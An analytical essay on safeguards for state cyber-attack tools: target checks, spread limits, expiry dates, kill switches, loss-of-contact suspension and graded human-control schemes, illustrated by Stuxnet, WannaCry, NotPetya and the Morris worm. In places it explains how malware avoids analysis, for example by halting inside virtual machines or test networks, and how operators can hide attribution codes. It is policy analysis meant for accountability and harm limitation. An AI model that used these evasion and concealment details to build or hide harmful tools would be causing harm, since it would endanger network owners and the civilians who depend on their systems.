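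The operator's choice depends as much on other assumptions. The operator would keep the link if the loss from detection were less than 5 units, as it might be for a cheap tool that the state planned to abandon anyway. The operator would also keep it if the unsupervised tool's conspicuous behaviour led defenders to detect it more than 20 per cent of the time, even if that were still less often than with the link, or if the chance of unintended harm without the link were above 9 per cent.

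Removing the link would instead be better for everyone if the chance of harm without it were below 1.4 per cent, for example because the tool could run only on one distinctive machine and engineers had tested it thoroughly. It would also be better if detection caused a loss of more than 100 units. An agency might claim that its operation was important enough to justify such a figure, and outsiders would find this hard to check because the operation is secret.

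The total for everyone also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The table treats detection only as a loss, but the utility would benefit from discovering the implant. Leaving out the operator's losses from detection gives totals of 5 and 25, so the link is still the better option. Counting the defender's benefit would strengthen the case for the link, since a link makes detection more likely. The example also assumes that detection and harm are unrelated. In practice, defenders who find an implant early may prevent the harm, and a blackout at a hospital would start an investigation that might find the implant.

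### Marks that identify the operator later

Operators would bear more of the harm they cause if they had to leave identifying marks in their tools. Herpig proposes this for active cyber defence, in which a government uses technical measures to neutralise, limit or attribute an ongoing malicious operation. The government might leave contact details in an implant's code or in a text file on the affected machine. It could also publish a rule that lets anyone recognise the tool's files, as the German police did for the modified file they used against Emotet.

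The marks would help the target understand who was behind an intrusion and why. An intelligence agency that enters a foreign server to stop an attack may appear to be spying, and a military unit that does the same may appear to be preparing for war. Herpig wants targets to be able to learn afterwards that the operation was a response to an attack. Owners of affected systems who were not adversaries should also receive a notice, for example within 90 days of the operation's end.

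The proposal does not cover espionage or sabotage in general. Adams and colleagues argue more broadly that major powers must make offensive operations more predictable to reduce the risk to everyone who depends on shared networks. Marks might help by making a state answer for its mistakes, but they would not let a victim predict or stop an operation in progress.

The main objection to marking a tool is the loss of secrecy. A defender who finds the mark too early could end the operation, and a published rule for recognising one copy of the tool would help defenders find every other copy. Espionage would often lose its value if the target discovered it, even years later, because the target could then work out what the spies knew. Herpig accepts that governments will want to classify most operational details. He would let them hide or encrypt the mark until the mission is complete and decide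 case by case how much to publish, though he thinks they should lean towards openness.

The operator could technically conceal the state's identity for a time. It could write a secret message naming the state and the particular operation, compute a short code from it and place only the code in the tool. If the message were well designed, nobody could work it out from the code. When the state later published the message, anyone could repeat the calculation and check that the codes matched. The message must identify the particular operation, because otherwise another attacker could copy the code into a different tool and shift the blame. A plain text file offers no such protection, and Herpig recognises that an attacker might pretend to be conducting active defence while pursuing something else.

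A harder problem is that the state decides whether to publish the message after it knows how the operation went. A government has little to lose by claiming an implant that removed malware without incident, but it has strong reason to keep quiet about one that cut off a hospital, and observers will then learn nothing from the code.

The invented numbers show why states might not adopt marks voluntarily. If marks raised the operator's share of the harm from 5 to 15 per cent, its expected loss would be 3.75 units with the link and 4.75 without it, so it would now choose the link. The total loss to everyone would fall from 26 units to 8, but the operator's own expected loss would rise from 2.25 units, with no marks and no link, to 3.75. It would need some other reason to accept marks, such as a domestic law or a belief that rival states would accept them too.

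Domestic oversight could provide some accountability without telling the adversary anything. Herpig recommends secure records of each operation and, where feasible, reports to a legislative committee afterwards. If the committee also received the secret message before the operation began, the government could not later deny to its legislature that the tool was its own. The committee could then ask why the operator had no way to restore the hospital's power, even if the public and the hospital never learned who had cut it.

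## Automatic stop conditions and how they have performed

An operator who gives up the command link can still limit a tool by building in stop conditions, which are rules that make the tool pause or end when a stated event occurs. In the attack on the generating plant, the implant might act only on the control computer, restore the power after two hours without waiting for an order, and delete itself at the end of the week. These rules need no outside messages, so they create no extra traffic for defenders to notice, but they depend on what their designers foresaw.

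Raymond and colleagues found such rules throughout the 18 viruses, worms and espionage tools in their survey. They separate active from passive control and sort the rules into five "planes". The geographic plane covers controls that need someone near the target, such as a visitor who plugs in a USB stick. The physical plane covers hardware, including serial numbers and attached devices, and the logical plane covers software, network addresses and language settings. The cyber persona plane covers accounts and other online identities, and the supervisory plane covers the people and systems that can start, stop or redirect the tool. The implant in the plant could check the control computer's serial number, its software and the engineer's account name, so that it would act on a wrong machine only if all three matched.

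Raymond and colleagues believe that careful design can greatly reduce unwanted effects. Their survey shows that designers can choose from many controls, but it does not measure how often those controls work.

In a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Blumbergs, a researcher at Latvia's computer emergency response team, lists three safeguards. Geofencing limits a tool's effects to particular network addresses. Kill switches, in his usage, tie the tool to conditions and events in the target's network, though the term usually means a way for a person or an outside signal to stop a tool already released. Access lists specify who may use the command infrastructure. The Microsoft Exchange backdoors, which had easily guessed passwords, lacked this protection. Designers can put these safeguards in the tool itself or in the infrastructure that controls it.

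Blumbergs would let developers build freely and add the restrictions just before deployment, because the legal and operational limits depend on the situation. Until then, the tools would stay in an isolated test network. But anyone who steals a tool from storage gets a version without restrictions. Blumbergs mentions EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that leaked from the US National Security Agency and was then used by other attackers in two global outbreaks. Adding restrictions earlier might not have helped much, though, since a skilled thief can remove them.

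The main safeguards have different triggers and tend to fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Action | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | The machine does not fit the authorised description | The tool stays inactive | The description fits other machines, or civilians depend on the right one |
| Limit on spread | The tool reaches a set number of copies or the edge of a permitted network | It stops copying itself | Each copy keeps its own count, or the network extends further than expected |
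| Expiry date | The machine's clock passes a set date | It stops for good | The clock is wrong or the date is too late |
| Kill switch | A person or outside signal orders a stop | It stops and may delete itself | The order does not arrive, or somebody else sends it |
| Suspension on loss of contact | Expected messages fail to arrive | It pauses until a person authorises it again | An ordinary network fault has the same effect |
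| Suspension on abnormal behaviour | A measurement leaves its expected range | It pauses until a person authorises it again | Nobody chose to measure what went wrong |
| Reversible effects | A timer or an order ends the attack | It restores the earlier state | Indirect damage remains |

### Target checks

Stuxnet is the best-documented test of a target check. It could infect many Windows computers, but its designers restricted the damage to particular industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. One version of the check required a certain Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by either of two companies, one in Iran and one in Finland.

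*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an even more specific check in an earlier version. That version read the labels that engineers had given to the plant's valves and sensors. The labels had to name a module between A21 and A28 and fit a cascade, or linked group, of 164 centrifuges. Stuxnet repeated the check whenever someone loaded a new program onto the controller, in case the system had changed. It also waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. The designers probably added these conditions mainly to make the sabotage work, but the conditions also protected other plants.

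By 29 September 2010, Symantec, an American security company, had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Analysts disagree about how much harm the worm did outside its target. Raymond and colleagues consider the harm small because the worm did nothing on machines that failed its checks, although the owners had to pay to remove it. Symantec calls the additional infections themselves "collateral damage". While the worm was still spreading, Cert-IST's *The Stuxnet worm (continued)* warned that Stuxnet could probably attack other industrial sites by mistake.

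No such attack has become public, which suggests that the physical damage was confined to Natanz. But cleanup could still have been expensive. If each of the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran took two hours to clean, at an assumed $50 an hour, the labour alone would have cost $4 million. Most of the infected computers inside Iran probably had nothing to do with Natanz either.

There is a similar disagreement about cyber operations in general. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyberattacks and that the effects may be temporary. The International Committee of the Red Cross's working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns of "significant unintended and incidental effects". These views are compatible if most operations do little harm to outsiders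 and a few do a great deal.

A target check can work as designed and still let a tool act on the wrong machine. *Scenario 10*, a legal exercise from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes hypothetical self-copying malware that searches for a model of industrial controller used by several states. Both an enemy's controller and a neutral country's would pass the check.

A check that limits an attack to the intended machine may still not protect the people who depend on that machine. In an example from Blumbergs, a military unit sends its daily reports over a leased satellite link. Attackers interfere with the link, unaware that emergency services also use it to coordinate rescues after a natural disaster, and civilians die. A more precise description of the link would not have prevented the deaths, because the attackers had found the link they were looking for.

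The July 2021 attack on Iran's railways raises a similar problem. The attackers used Meteor, a program that destroys data. Herpig quotes the analyst JD Work, who found that the attack was highly scripted. The script limited Meteor to specified parts of the railway's systems. The Iranian news agency Fars first reported hundreds of delayed or cancelled trains, but then replaced its report with a railway spokesman's denial of any disruption. If the first report was correct, many civilians were affected even though Meteor struck only its specified targets.

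A detailed list of targets can also reveal the attacker's intentions. The labels Stuxnet looked for matched publicly known names of modules at Natanz. Raymond and colleagues point out that if analysts had examined the worm before it damaged any centrifuges, Iran might have guessed the target and strengthened its defences. An operator may therefore prefer a vague check, even though it protects outsiders less well.

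The designers of Gauss, malware that researchers identified in 2012, encrypted its payload and did not include the key. Gauss computes a possible key from the machine's installed software and certain system settings, so the payload can run only on a machine with the right combination. Researchers had still not decrypted the payload when Raymond and colleagues published their survey in 2013.

This method makes the target check hard to remove and hides what the check tests for. But the method can stop the tool unnecessarily, since the key may change if the target's owner installs another program. It also prevents outsiders from learning what the payload would do, so the owner of an infected machine cannot tell how urgent the threat is.

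### Limits on spread

The Morris worm shows how a small exception can defeat a limit on spread. The worm, which Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988, checked whether a machine was already infected and normally left infected machines alone. An administrator might have protected a healthy machine by making it look infected, so Morris made the worm harder to eradicate by programming it to skip the check one time in seven.

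A machine that received 70 attempts at infection would therefore end up with about ten extra copies of the worm. Each copy made more attempts, which created more copies and slowed the machines down. According to Raymond and colleagues, Morris had not understood how fast the worm could spread and had not fully tested it. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, but this is little more than a guess. The US General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

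Stuxnet had a different kind of limit. A copy on a USB drive was supposed to delete itself after infecting three computers. Raymond and colleagues, citing earlier analysis, say that this limit failed, as did a rule that should have deleted the worm after 21 days. They say this error caused Stuxnet to spread to several countries. Symantec describes the three-computer limit as if it worked, and the 21-day rule as a condition for infecting new drives instead.

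Symantec's evidence does not show whether the limit worked. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations. In the part of the data it examined closely, most computers had passed the worm to only one other, which is consistent with a working limit. But Symantec thinks the small number of copies it recovered may explain more of this pattern than the limit does.

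Even a working limit would have capped only the number of infections from each drive, not the total. If each infected drive infects three computers, and each of those infects one new drive, the first round produces three infected computers, the second nine and the tenth 59,049. Limiting the total number of copies would require the copies to share a count, which they cannot do reliably without communicating. Raymond and colleagues classify counters of this kind as active controls, which seems wrong under their own definition, because a counter can work without an outside decision-maker.

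Designers can also try to confine a tool to one network or country. NotPetya, which began spreading on 27 June 2017, shows why this is difficult. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so its first victims were organisations that did business in Ukraine. It then spread through their internal networks using the EternalBlue exploit and stolen passwords. Some of these networks belonged to multinational companies, so the damage reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and others far from Ukraine.

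The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. It is unclear whether the attackers expected the worm to leave Ukraine or did not care. A rough White House estimate put the total damage across many countries at more than $10 billion. Maersk's chairman said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

Stuxnet also spread mainly within local networks or through removable drives, yet Symantec found 1,800 different network domain names among the 12,000 infections. Symantec thinks the worm left the original organisations through their dealings with partners. Limiting a worm to local networks is therefore a poor way to keep it within one country, since companies connect their offices and exchange files across borders.

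Geofencing might have narrowed NotPetya's spread, but a machine's local address doesn't reliably show where it is. Many organisations use the same ranges of private addresses inside their networks, so an office computer in Kyiv and another in Copenhagen can have identical local addresses. Raymond and colleagues recommend also looking at the surrounding network, including its routers, to better estimate a machine's location.

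### Expiry dates

An expiry date is simple to write and needs no information about the target. The Code Red II worm stopped on 1 October 2001, and MyDoom stopped spreading on 12 February 2004. Welchia, a worm designed to remove the Blaster worm and repair the flaw Blaster had used, stopped on 1 January 2004.

Stuxnet checked the date more than once during installation and would not infect a computer after 24 June 2012. Researchers first reported the worm in June 2010, so it could keep spreading for two years after its discovery. An earlier date would have protected more outsiders, but the operators did not know how long the worm would take to reach its target. They could have set an earlier date and extended it with updates, but this would have required more communication with the worm.

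Expiry also fails when a computer's clock is wrong. If a machine's battery dies and its clock resets to 2001 at every start, a tool that should expire in 2012 could remain active indefinitely. The tool can check the clock against other records, such as files dated 2013, but a few wrongly dated files might then stop it too early.

A tool can stop spreading and still remain on a machine. Stuxnet 0.5 had an end date of 4 July 2009. Years later, Symantec found a small number of dormant copies around the world in project files for Siemens controllers. The end date had stopped these copies from spreading, but the owners of the files still had to find and remove them. An automatic shutdown that also deleted the tool would save owners this work, but it would destroy evidence they might need to identify the attacker.

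### Kill switches

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May 2017. On each newly infected machine, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and stopped if it received an answer. Nobody had registered the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, did so that day to track the worm. He did not know that this would halt most of its spread.

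Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that WannaCry had more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 34 per cent of National Health Service trusts in England, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The reason WannaCry had this check is uncertain. Its developers may have wanted to prevent researchers from studying the worm, in which case the check became a kill switch by accident. Test environments often answer requests to any address, so an answer from an address that does not exist would suggest that the worm was running in one.

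WannaCry's switch did not protect every computer. Some could reach the internet only through a proxy server, which the worm could not use, so they never received the response that would have stopped it. An administrator who blocked the suspicious address would have caused the same problem. Registering the address also did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Other people released versions without a working switch, and some tried to overwhelm the address with traffic so that the original worm would start spreading again.

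Hutchins could stop WannaCry because its switch accepted an answer from anyone. A state would probably not want such a switch in its own tool, since defenders could stop the tool as soon as they understood the switch. The Code Red worm of 2001 was even easier to stop on a single machine, because it would not infect a computer that had a file called "notworm".

Designers can require a digital signature on the stop order, so that only the holder of a secret key can issue it. This would keep defenders and rival states from using the order, but it would also keep outsiders from using it to end an outbreak that the operator could not or would not end. A state could give another agency a copy of the key so that the people running the operation were not the only ones who could stop it, though that agency would still need a way to deliver the order.

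Stuxnet's operators lost their usual way to update the worm soon after it was discovered. It contacted two web domains for updates, and both were redirected to keep the attackers from controlling infected computers. By 22 August 2010, Symantec had also stopped seeing new infections reported from Iran, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. The operators might still have brought in a stop order on a USB drive, because copies of the worm could pass updates to one another within a local network. But this would have been slow, and someone would have had to carry the drive to each isolated network.

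### Suspension on loss of contact

WannaCry continued when it received no answer. A safer tool would suspend itself whenever regular permission to continue failed to arrive. Engineers call a similar mechanism a dead man's switch. If defenders blocked the link or took over the command server, the tool would pause even though its operator could no longer order it to.

The designers must choose how many failed contacts in a row should trigger the suspension. Suppose the implant contacts its operator every hour and each contact has a 2 per cent chance of failing for ordinary reasons. If the implant suspended itself after one failure, it would stop unnecessarily about once every two days. If it waited for three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, it would stop unnecessarily about once in 14 years. But one broken cable could easily cause three failures in a row, so false stops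 would be much more common than that.

Waiting also gives a fault more time to spread. A fault that doubled every ten minutes would grow more than 260,000-fold in three hours. Designers can reduce this risk by making the implant stop spreading after the first missed message and suspend its other activities only after the third.

They also have to decide what a suspended tool should do if its attack has already begun. An implant that had cut the plant's power would need to restore it before pausing, or the hospital would be left without power. Some operations may have no safe stopping point, such as when a tool is halfway through replacing the software on a controller.

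A rule that stops a tool unless it has regular contact with its operators is hard to use against an isolated target. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 was set to stop contacting its command servers on 11 January 2009, 174 days before it would stop spreading, so it could receive no new orders from those servers during that time. Its designers had intended it for networks without internet access, where such a rule would have stopped it before it did anything. They could instead have allowed each copy a fixed number of days without contact, but the operation would then have failed if it took longer than they expected.

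### Suspension on abnormal behaviour

A tool can also pause when its own activity or surroundings look wrong. Herpig recommends that governments define "circuit breaker conditions" when they assess the likely impact of an active cyber defence operation. In the invented case, the implant might suspend itself if it found more than five computers where the planners expected two, or if the generator's temperature rose above a set level.

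Such a rule can respond to an unexpected cause if it changes something the tool measures. The implant could respond to the generator overheating, whatever the reason. But a copy of a worm may behave normally by its own measurements while the outbreak as a whole does not. A copy of the Morris worm that counted only its own attempts would have detected nothing unusual, even on a computer that dozens of other copies had brought to a halt. Similarly, the implant in the plant would not detect the blackout at the hospital.

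False alarms are likely if serious faults are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 operations start to go wrong. A rule that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the others would produce 9 justified suspensions and about 50 false ones. If the designers relaxed the rule to wrongly stop only 1 per cent, false suspensions would fall to about 10, but the rule might catch only 6 of the 10 faults. The operator would lose fewer missions, but outsiders would suffer 3 more accidents. An operator who bears little of the harm to outsiders therefore has a reason to prefer the relaxed rule.

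There is little public evidence about how well these rules prevent harm. Malware authors have often used similar triggers, but to protect their attacks rather than the victims. The Storm worm stopped if it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use to study malware. Conficker, a worm from 2008, deleted itself if it detected an attempt at analysis. These examples show that software can recognise some unusual surroundings.

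### Reversible effects

If a tool's effects are reversible, stopping it can also repair some of the harm. Herpig suggests that governments develop implants with several possible effects, from harmless and reversible to permanent, so that operators can start with the mildest. He cites an operation that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, designed with three such stages. They ranged from reversible "Rickrolling", the prank of unexpectedly playing a Rick Astley song, to an irreversible effect called "Dark Wall".

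A government can also reduce the need to reverse its changes by making fewer of them. In 2021, the FBI removed backdoors that attackers had left on Microsoft Exchange servers, but it did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in. The owners still had to fix that flaw themselves, but the FBI avoided making further changes to computers whose configuration it might not fully have understood.

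Reversal can fail for technical reasons. A tool that encrypts files can later restore them, as long as the operator keeps the key and can get it to the tool or the victim. If the key is lost, encryption does as much damage as deletion. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have helped victims, because the attackers had no workable way to restore their data.

A stop can also come too late. In the final part of its attack, Stuxnet 0.5 opened valves for three minutes and then blocked any changes for another six. An operator who noticed the problem ten minutes after this began could stop the next attack, but the centrifuges would already be damaged.

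When designers call a tool's effects reversible, they usually mean only its direct effect. Reconnecting a hospital's power would not undo deaths caused by the outage. A commander who relies on reversibility should therefore set the time limit according to how quickly people would suffer serious harm.

### Combining safeguards

Since each safeguard can fail, designers may use more than one. If two stops each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. With three such stops, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent.

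But stops in the same tool often share a fault. Suppose two stops each fail 10 per cent of the time in total, and a single fault disables both in 5 per cent of cases. If their other failures are independent, both stops fail together about 5.3 per cent of the time. Adding a third stop with the same weakness and failure rate would reduce this only to about 5.0 per cent. Adding one that also failed 10 per cent of the time, but independently of the other two, would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent.

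Stuxnet relied on the computer's clock for its general end date, its end date for infecting USB drives and an earlier end date for one of its methods of spreading. If the clock had been stuck in 2009, none of the three would have taken effect. Its target check did not use the date in the same way, so it protected against this fault better than another end date would have.

In the hypothetical attack, all the rules inside the implant would fail if the implant crashed. Before cutting the power, the operator could schedule a separate program on the control computer to restore power after two hours. This program would still work if the implant crashed, but not if the whole computer did. A backup on another machine would work even then, but it would give defenders one more thing to find.

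More safeguards also mean more false stops. If each of two stops wrongly halts 10 per cent of operations, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly halt 19 per cent. Three stops wrongly halt about 27 per cent. Designers can instead require two out of three stops to agree before the tool halts. If each stop has a 10 per cent chance of halting the tool wrongly and a 10 per cent chance of failing to halt it when it should, this rule reduces both chances to 2.8 per cent.

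This kind of vote works only if the three stops detect the same danger, as with three temperature sensors that check whether the generator is overheating. Voting is not useful for combining an expiry date with a target check, because a tool on the wrong machine should stop even if its expiry date is a month away.

Stops can also share a fault because the same people wrote them using the same intelligence. Planners who did not know about the hospital would leave it out of the target check and the list of abnormal events, and they might see no reason to restore the power early. Adding more rules based on that intelligence would not help, but a shorter time limit would, because it would shorten the blackout for everyone who depended on the plant, including those the planners did not know about.

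## The rule that more autonomy requires stronger safeguards

Each safeguard takes time to test and causes some false stops, so designers need a way to decide how many a particular tool should have. The proposed rule bases this decision on autonomy. The less a person controls a tool while it runs, the stronger its built-in stops must be. Writers on responsible cyber operations have been moving towards this rule since 2021, though they ask for different things and don't specify how much stronger the safeguards should be.

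### How the rule developed

Adams and colleagues published an early version of the rule in August 2021 under the heading "Constrain Automation". They ask for the same kill switch and target checks whether a worm picks addresses at random or plans its own route, so the safeguards they require don't get stronger as autonomy increases. Taken literally, their demand that an operator be able to stop a worm at all times would also forbid any worm meant for an isolated network.

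The following month, in an analysis of the attack on Iran's railways, JD Work, who co-wrote the article with three others, also called for human supervision. According to Herpig, who quotes the analysis, Work wanted "formal principles of target discrimination" built into the way operators command a tool, along with a "human on the loop". The software would have to distinguish the intended machines from others and lawful targets from unlawful ones, while a person watched and could intervene. This goes further than requiring a kill switch, which is of little use unless someone is monitoring the tool.

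Work thought that Meteor, the program used against the railways, showed this kind of care. Its developers seem to have duplicated its most important safeguards and made it report its condition so that operators kept control until the attack was over. He inferred this from the program itself, which shows what the developers built but not whether anyone read the reports.

Herpig (2021), in *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, recommended kill switches for automated and semi-automated measures, citing Adams and colleagues. He wanted safeguards for manual work too, such as dual control, in which two people must agree before either can act. He also did not assume that measures could always be carried out by hand. The removal of Emotet, for example, probably affected tens of thousands of computers, and at ten minutes each, 20,000 computers would take one person more than 3,300 hours.

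In 2023 Herpig wrote that a "higher degree of automation" needs "additional controls", and gave Work's target discrimination and human on the loop as examples. He also set a prior condition that tools should not spread without restrictions and should be automated "only where consistent with responsible control", so additional controls do not make every degree of automation acceptable. He did not define the degrees or say which controls each one needs.

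Herpig (2025), in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, uses the idea to judge other states' operations. One of his seven "red flags" is a lack or loss of operational control, for instance when a state releases a worm without a reliable kill switch. He cites Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry as examples. WannaCry did have a kill switch, but it was not a reliable one, since a stranger found it by luck. Herpig wants affected states to respond to such operations, and thinks it may be permissible to disable an inadequately controlled worm before it takes full effect. The prospect of such a response gives operators a reason to build reliable ways to stop their worms, provided that outsiders can tell whether a worm has them.

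Herpig also raises a red flag over the railway attack, but for causing widespread psychological harm. The attackers disrupted a public service and put messages on station boards telling passengers to call the Supreme Leader's office. Two years earlier, he had cited Meteor as a tool apparently designed with controls in mind. Both judgements can be right, because stronger safeguards keep a tool within its orders without making those orders acceptable.

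Most of these proposals rely on a person to stop the tool. Herpig's circuit breaker conditions come closer to automatic suspension, but he wants planners to define them for every active defence operation, however automated. The case for requiring a tool to stop itself is strongest when the operator has given up the command link, because any additional control then has to be inside the tool or on a machine near it.

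### Keeping the risk constant

A simple calculation shows why less supervision calls for better automatic stops. A run goes wrong if a fault occurs, the operator fails to catch it in time and the automatic stops fail to catch it as well:

Residual risk = fault rate × (1 − human catch rate) × (1 − automatic catch rate)

Suppose faults occur in 10 per cent of runs, the operator catches 90 per cent of them, and the automatic stops catch 50 per cent of those the operator misses. In 1,000 runs, 100 have faults. The operator misses 10, the stops catch 5, and the other 5 runs go wrong, or 0.5 per cent of the total. If the commander then gives the tool more autonomy, so that the operator catches only 20 per cent of faults, the operator will miss 80. To keep the number of bad runs at 5, the stops must catch 75 of those 80, or 93.75 per cent.

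| Faults the operator catches | Faults the automatic stops must catch |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 93.75% |
| 0% | 95% |

Most of the increase comes early, while the operator still catches at least half the faults. When the operator catches half, the stops must catch 90 per cent, and removing the operator raises that only to 95 per cent. A commander who moves from approving every action to supervising several tools at once may therefore need nearly all the safeguards required for a tool that runs alone.

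High catch rates are also harder to demonstrate. If designers plant faults in a test network and a stop catches 5 out of 5, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least half of such faults. To be equally confident that it catches at least 93.75 per cent, they would need it to catch 47 out of 47. These tests also cover only the faults that designers have thought of. Adams and colleagues recommend running such tests on cyber ranges, which imitate real networks, but accept that testing is not infallible.

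The formula assumes that the operator's failures and the stops' failures are independent, so the stops are as likely to catch a fault the operator misses as any other fault. If the stops catch only obvious faults, which the operator would have caught anyway, they add nothing. In the first example, 10 runs in 1,000 would then go wrong instead of 5.

Faults that neither the operator nor the stops can detect are worse. If 1 fault in 20 is of this kind, those faults alone will spoil 5 runs in 1,000. That uses up the whole allowance, even if the stops catch every other fault. The hospital blackout in the invented attack is one of these faults.

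The operator and the stops can also miss different faults. An operator may be too slow for a fault that spreads in seconds but good at noticing that a machine has an odd name. Stops designed for fast faults would then catch a larger share of the faults the operator misses than of all faults. When designers can include only a few stops, they should choose those that catch the faults the operator is likely to miss.

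Adding an automatic stop can also make operators less attentive because they trust it to catch faults. If the operator in the first example now catches 60 per cent of faults instead of 90, 20 bad runs will get through instead of 5. Testing the operator and the stops separately would not reveal this, so designers need to test them together.

### A graded scheme

To know which safeguards a tool must have before its release, a commander has to consider how much harm it could do as well as how autonomous it is. In his 2021 paper, Herpig points out that it may not matter if beacons that only send a signal go off automatically and indiscriminately, whereas trap files that encrypt an adversary's devices could escalate a conflict. According to *Active Cyber Defense Operations Case Studies Cheat Sheets*, published by his think tank, interface, the risk of automation likewise depends on the type of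 effect and the overall picture.

The table below, which no state has adopted, combines the two to illustrate how the rule could work. Each cell gives the minimum.

| Human role during the run | Slight, reversible harm | Costly harm, no danger to life | Danger to life or unlimited spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves each action** | Target check and expiry date | The same, plus suspension on loss of contact | The same, plus approval by two people and a separate timer that ends the effect |
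| **Supervises and can intervene** | Target check, expiry date and suspension on loss of contact | The same, plus a limit on spread and suspension on abnormal behaviour | The same, plus a separate timer that ends the effect and a kill switch that a second agency can also use |
| **Cannot intervene** | Target check, early expiry date and limit on spread | The same, plus shutdown on abnormal behaviour and a separate timer that ends the effect | Not permitted |

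A tool that nobody can reach has to shut down on abnormal behaviour rather than suspend itself, because no one could authorise it to resume. Before shutting down, it should undo its effects where it can.

The scheme works better if commanders grade each action instead of the whole tool. While the implant in the invented attack maps the utility's office network, the worst likely result is a crashed computer, so commanders might let it explore overnight without approval. Cutting the power could do more harm. The planners do not know about the hospital, and they would place the blackout in the middle column if they could assume that dangers they had not heard of did not exist. They should instead have to show that nobody's life depends on the plant. If they cannot, two people must approve the blackout, and a separate timer must be ready to restore the power. If the control computer had no command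 link, the scheme would forbid the attack.

Operators will have an interest in choosing a cell that requires weaker safeguards. An agency might claim that a person supervises its implants when one operator is watching 20 of them, or describe a blackout as merely costly. A body outside the operation could check the classification, but it would have to rely on much the same intelligence about the target.

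Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also reject a single level of human control for every weapon, but they would require a high level by default, both in choosing targets and in attacking them, and allow exceptions only through an international agreement. The bottom row of the table would therefore stay empty until states agreed what to put in it. Their main reason for caution is uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave, and behavior in computer networks is at least as uncertain. Agreement would be difficult because states would have to negotiate over tools whose existence they do not admit.

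### The Meaningful Human Control score

A three-row table treats all supervised tools alike. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a continuous measure, the Meaningful Human Control score, which is a weighted sum of a tool's ratings from 0 to 1 on five dimensions. The calculation for Stuxnet is as follows.

| Dimension | What earns a rating of 1 | Weight | Stuxnet's rating | Weight × rating |
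|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied the tool's behaviour in all the conditions of its intended use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Predict | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| Override | A designated operator can stop the tool at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
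| Audit | The state keeps a log of every action, and a body outside the unit can review it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.4395, or about 0.44** |

Nayak and colleagues compare this total with a threshold they base on two rules of the law of armed conflict: attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets, and must not cause excessive civilian harm. The threshold is 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. If π is 0.85 and R is 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For a wholly civilian target (π = 1), it rises to 0.98.

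The formula makes the threshold look more objective than it is. As Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit, so it is unclear how anyone would calculate the ratio. There is also no obvious reason why the required rating for Audit, for example, should equal the probability that a target is civilian. Nayak and colleagues assume these links and derive the threshold from them.

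Nayak and colleagues scored eleven state operations, all below 0.875. Industroyer2, a 2022 attack that defenders stopped in time, scored lowest at 0.19. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain lasting access to US critical infrastructure, scored highest at 0.66.

They describe their weights as illustrative and found no published study that would supply the numbers. They gave override the largest weight because both the European Union's AI Act and Red Cross guidance emphasise the ability to stop a system. The choice of weights makes little difference to the verdict on Stuxnet. A weighted average cannot be higher than its highest component, and Stuxnet's best rating is 0.60, so no weights could raise its score to 0.875.

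The ratings are a bigger problem. Nayak and colleagues worked from public reports and gave the lower rating wherever those lacked information, so an agency that kept perfect logs in secret would get a low rating for Audit. This pushes the scores down, which favours their finding that no operation passes, although they write that it does the opposite. NotPetya also gets 0.29 for Override, the same as Stuxnet, although the paper describes NotPetya as having no built-in way to abort, which should earn 0 under the scoring rules. Correcting this would lower NotPetya's total from 0.23 to 0.14. It would still fail, but the second decimal place in these scores means very little.

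As a partial check, Nayak and colleagues had three separate instances of a large language model score the same cases from the written criteria and one-line summaries. The three agreed closely, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. They gave every real operation a lower score than the paper did, with a maximum of 0.37. The check also undermined the paper's only example of a tool that passes, an invented defensive system with a real-time kill switch, logged actions and a public legal review. The paper had scored it at 0.91, but the model instances scored it between 0.80 and 0.82. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that it is uncertain whether any usable system could pass.

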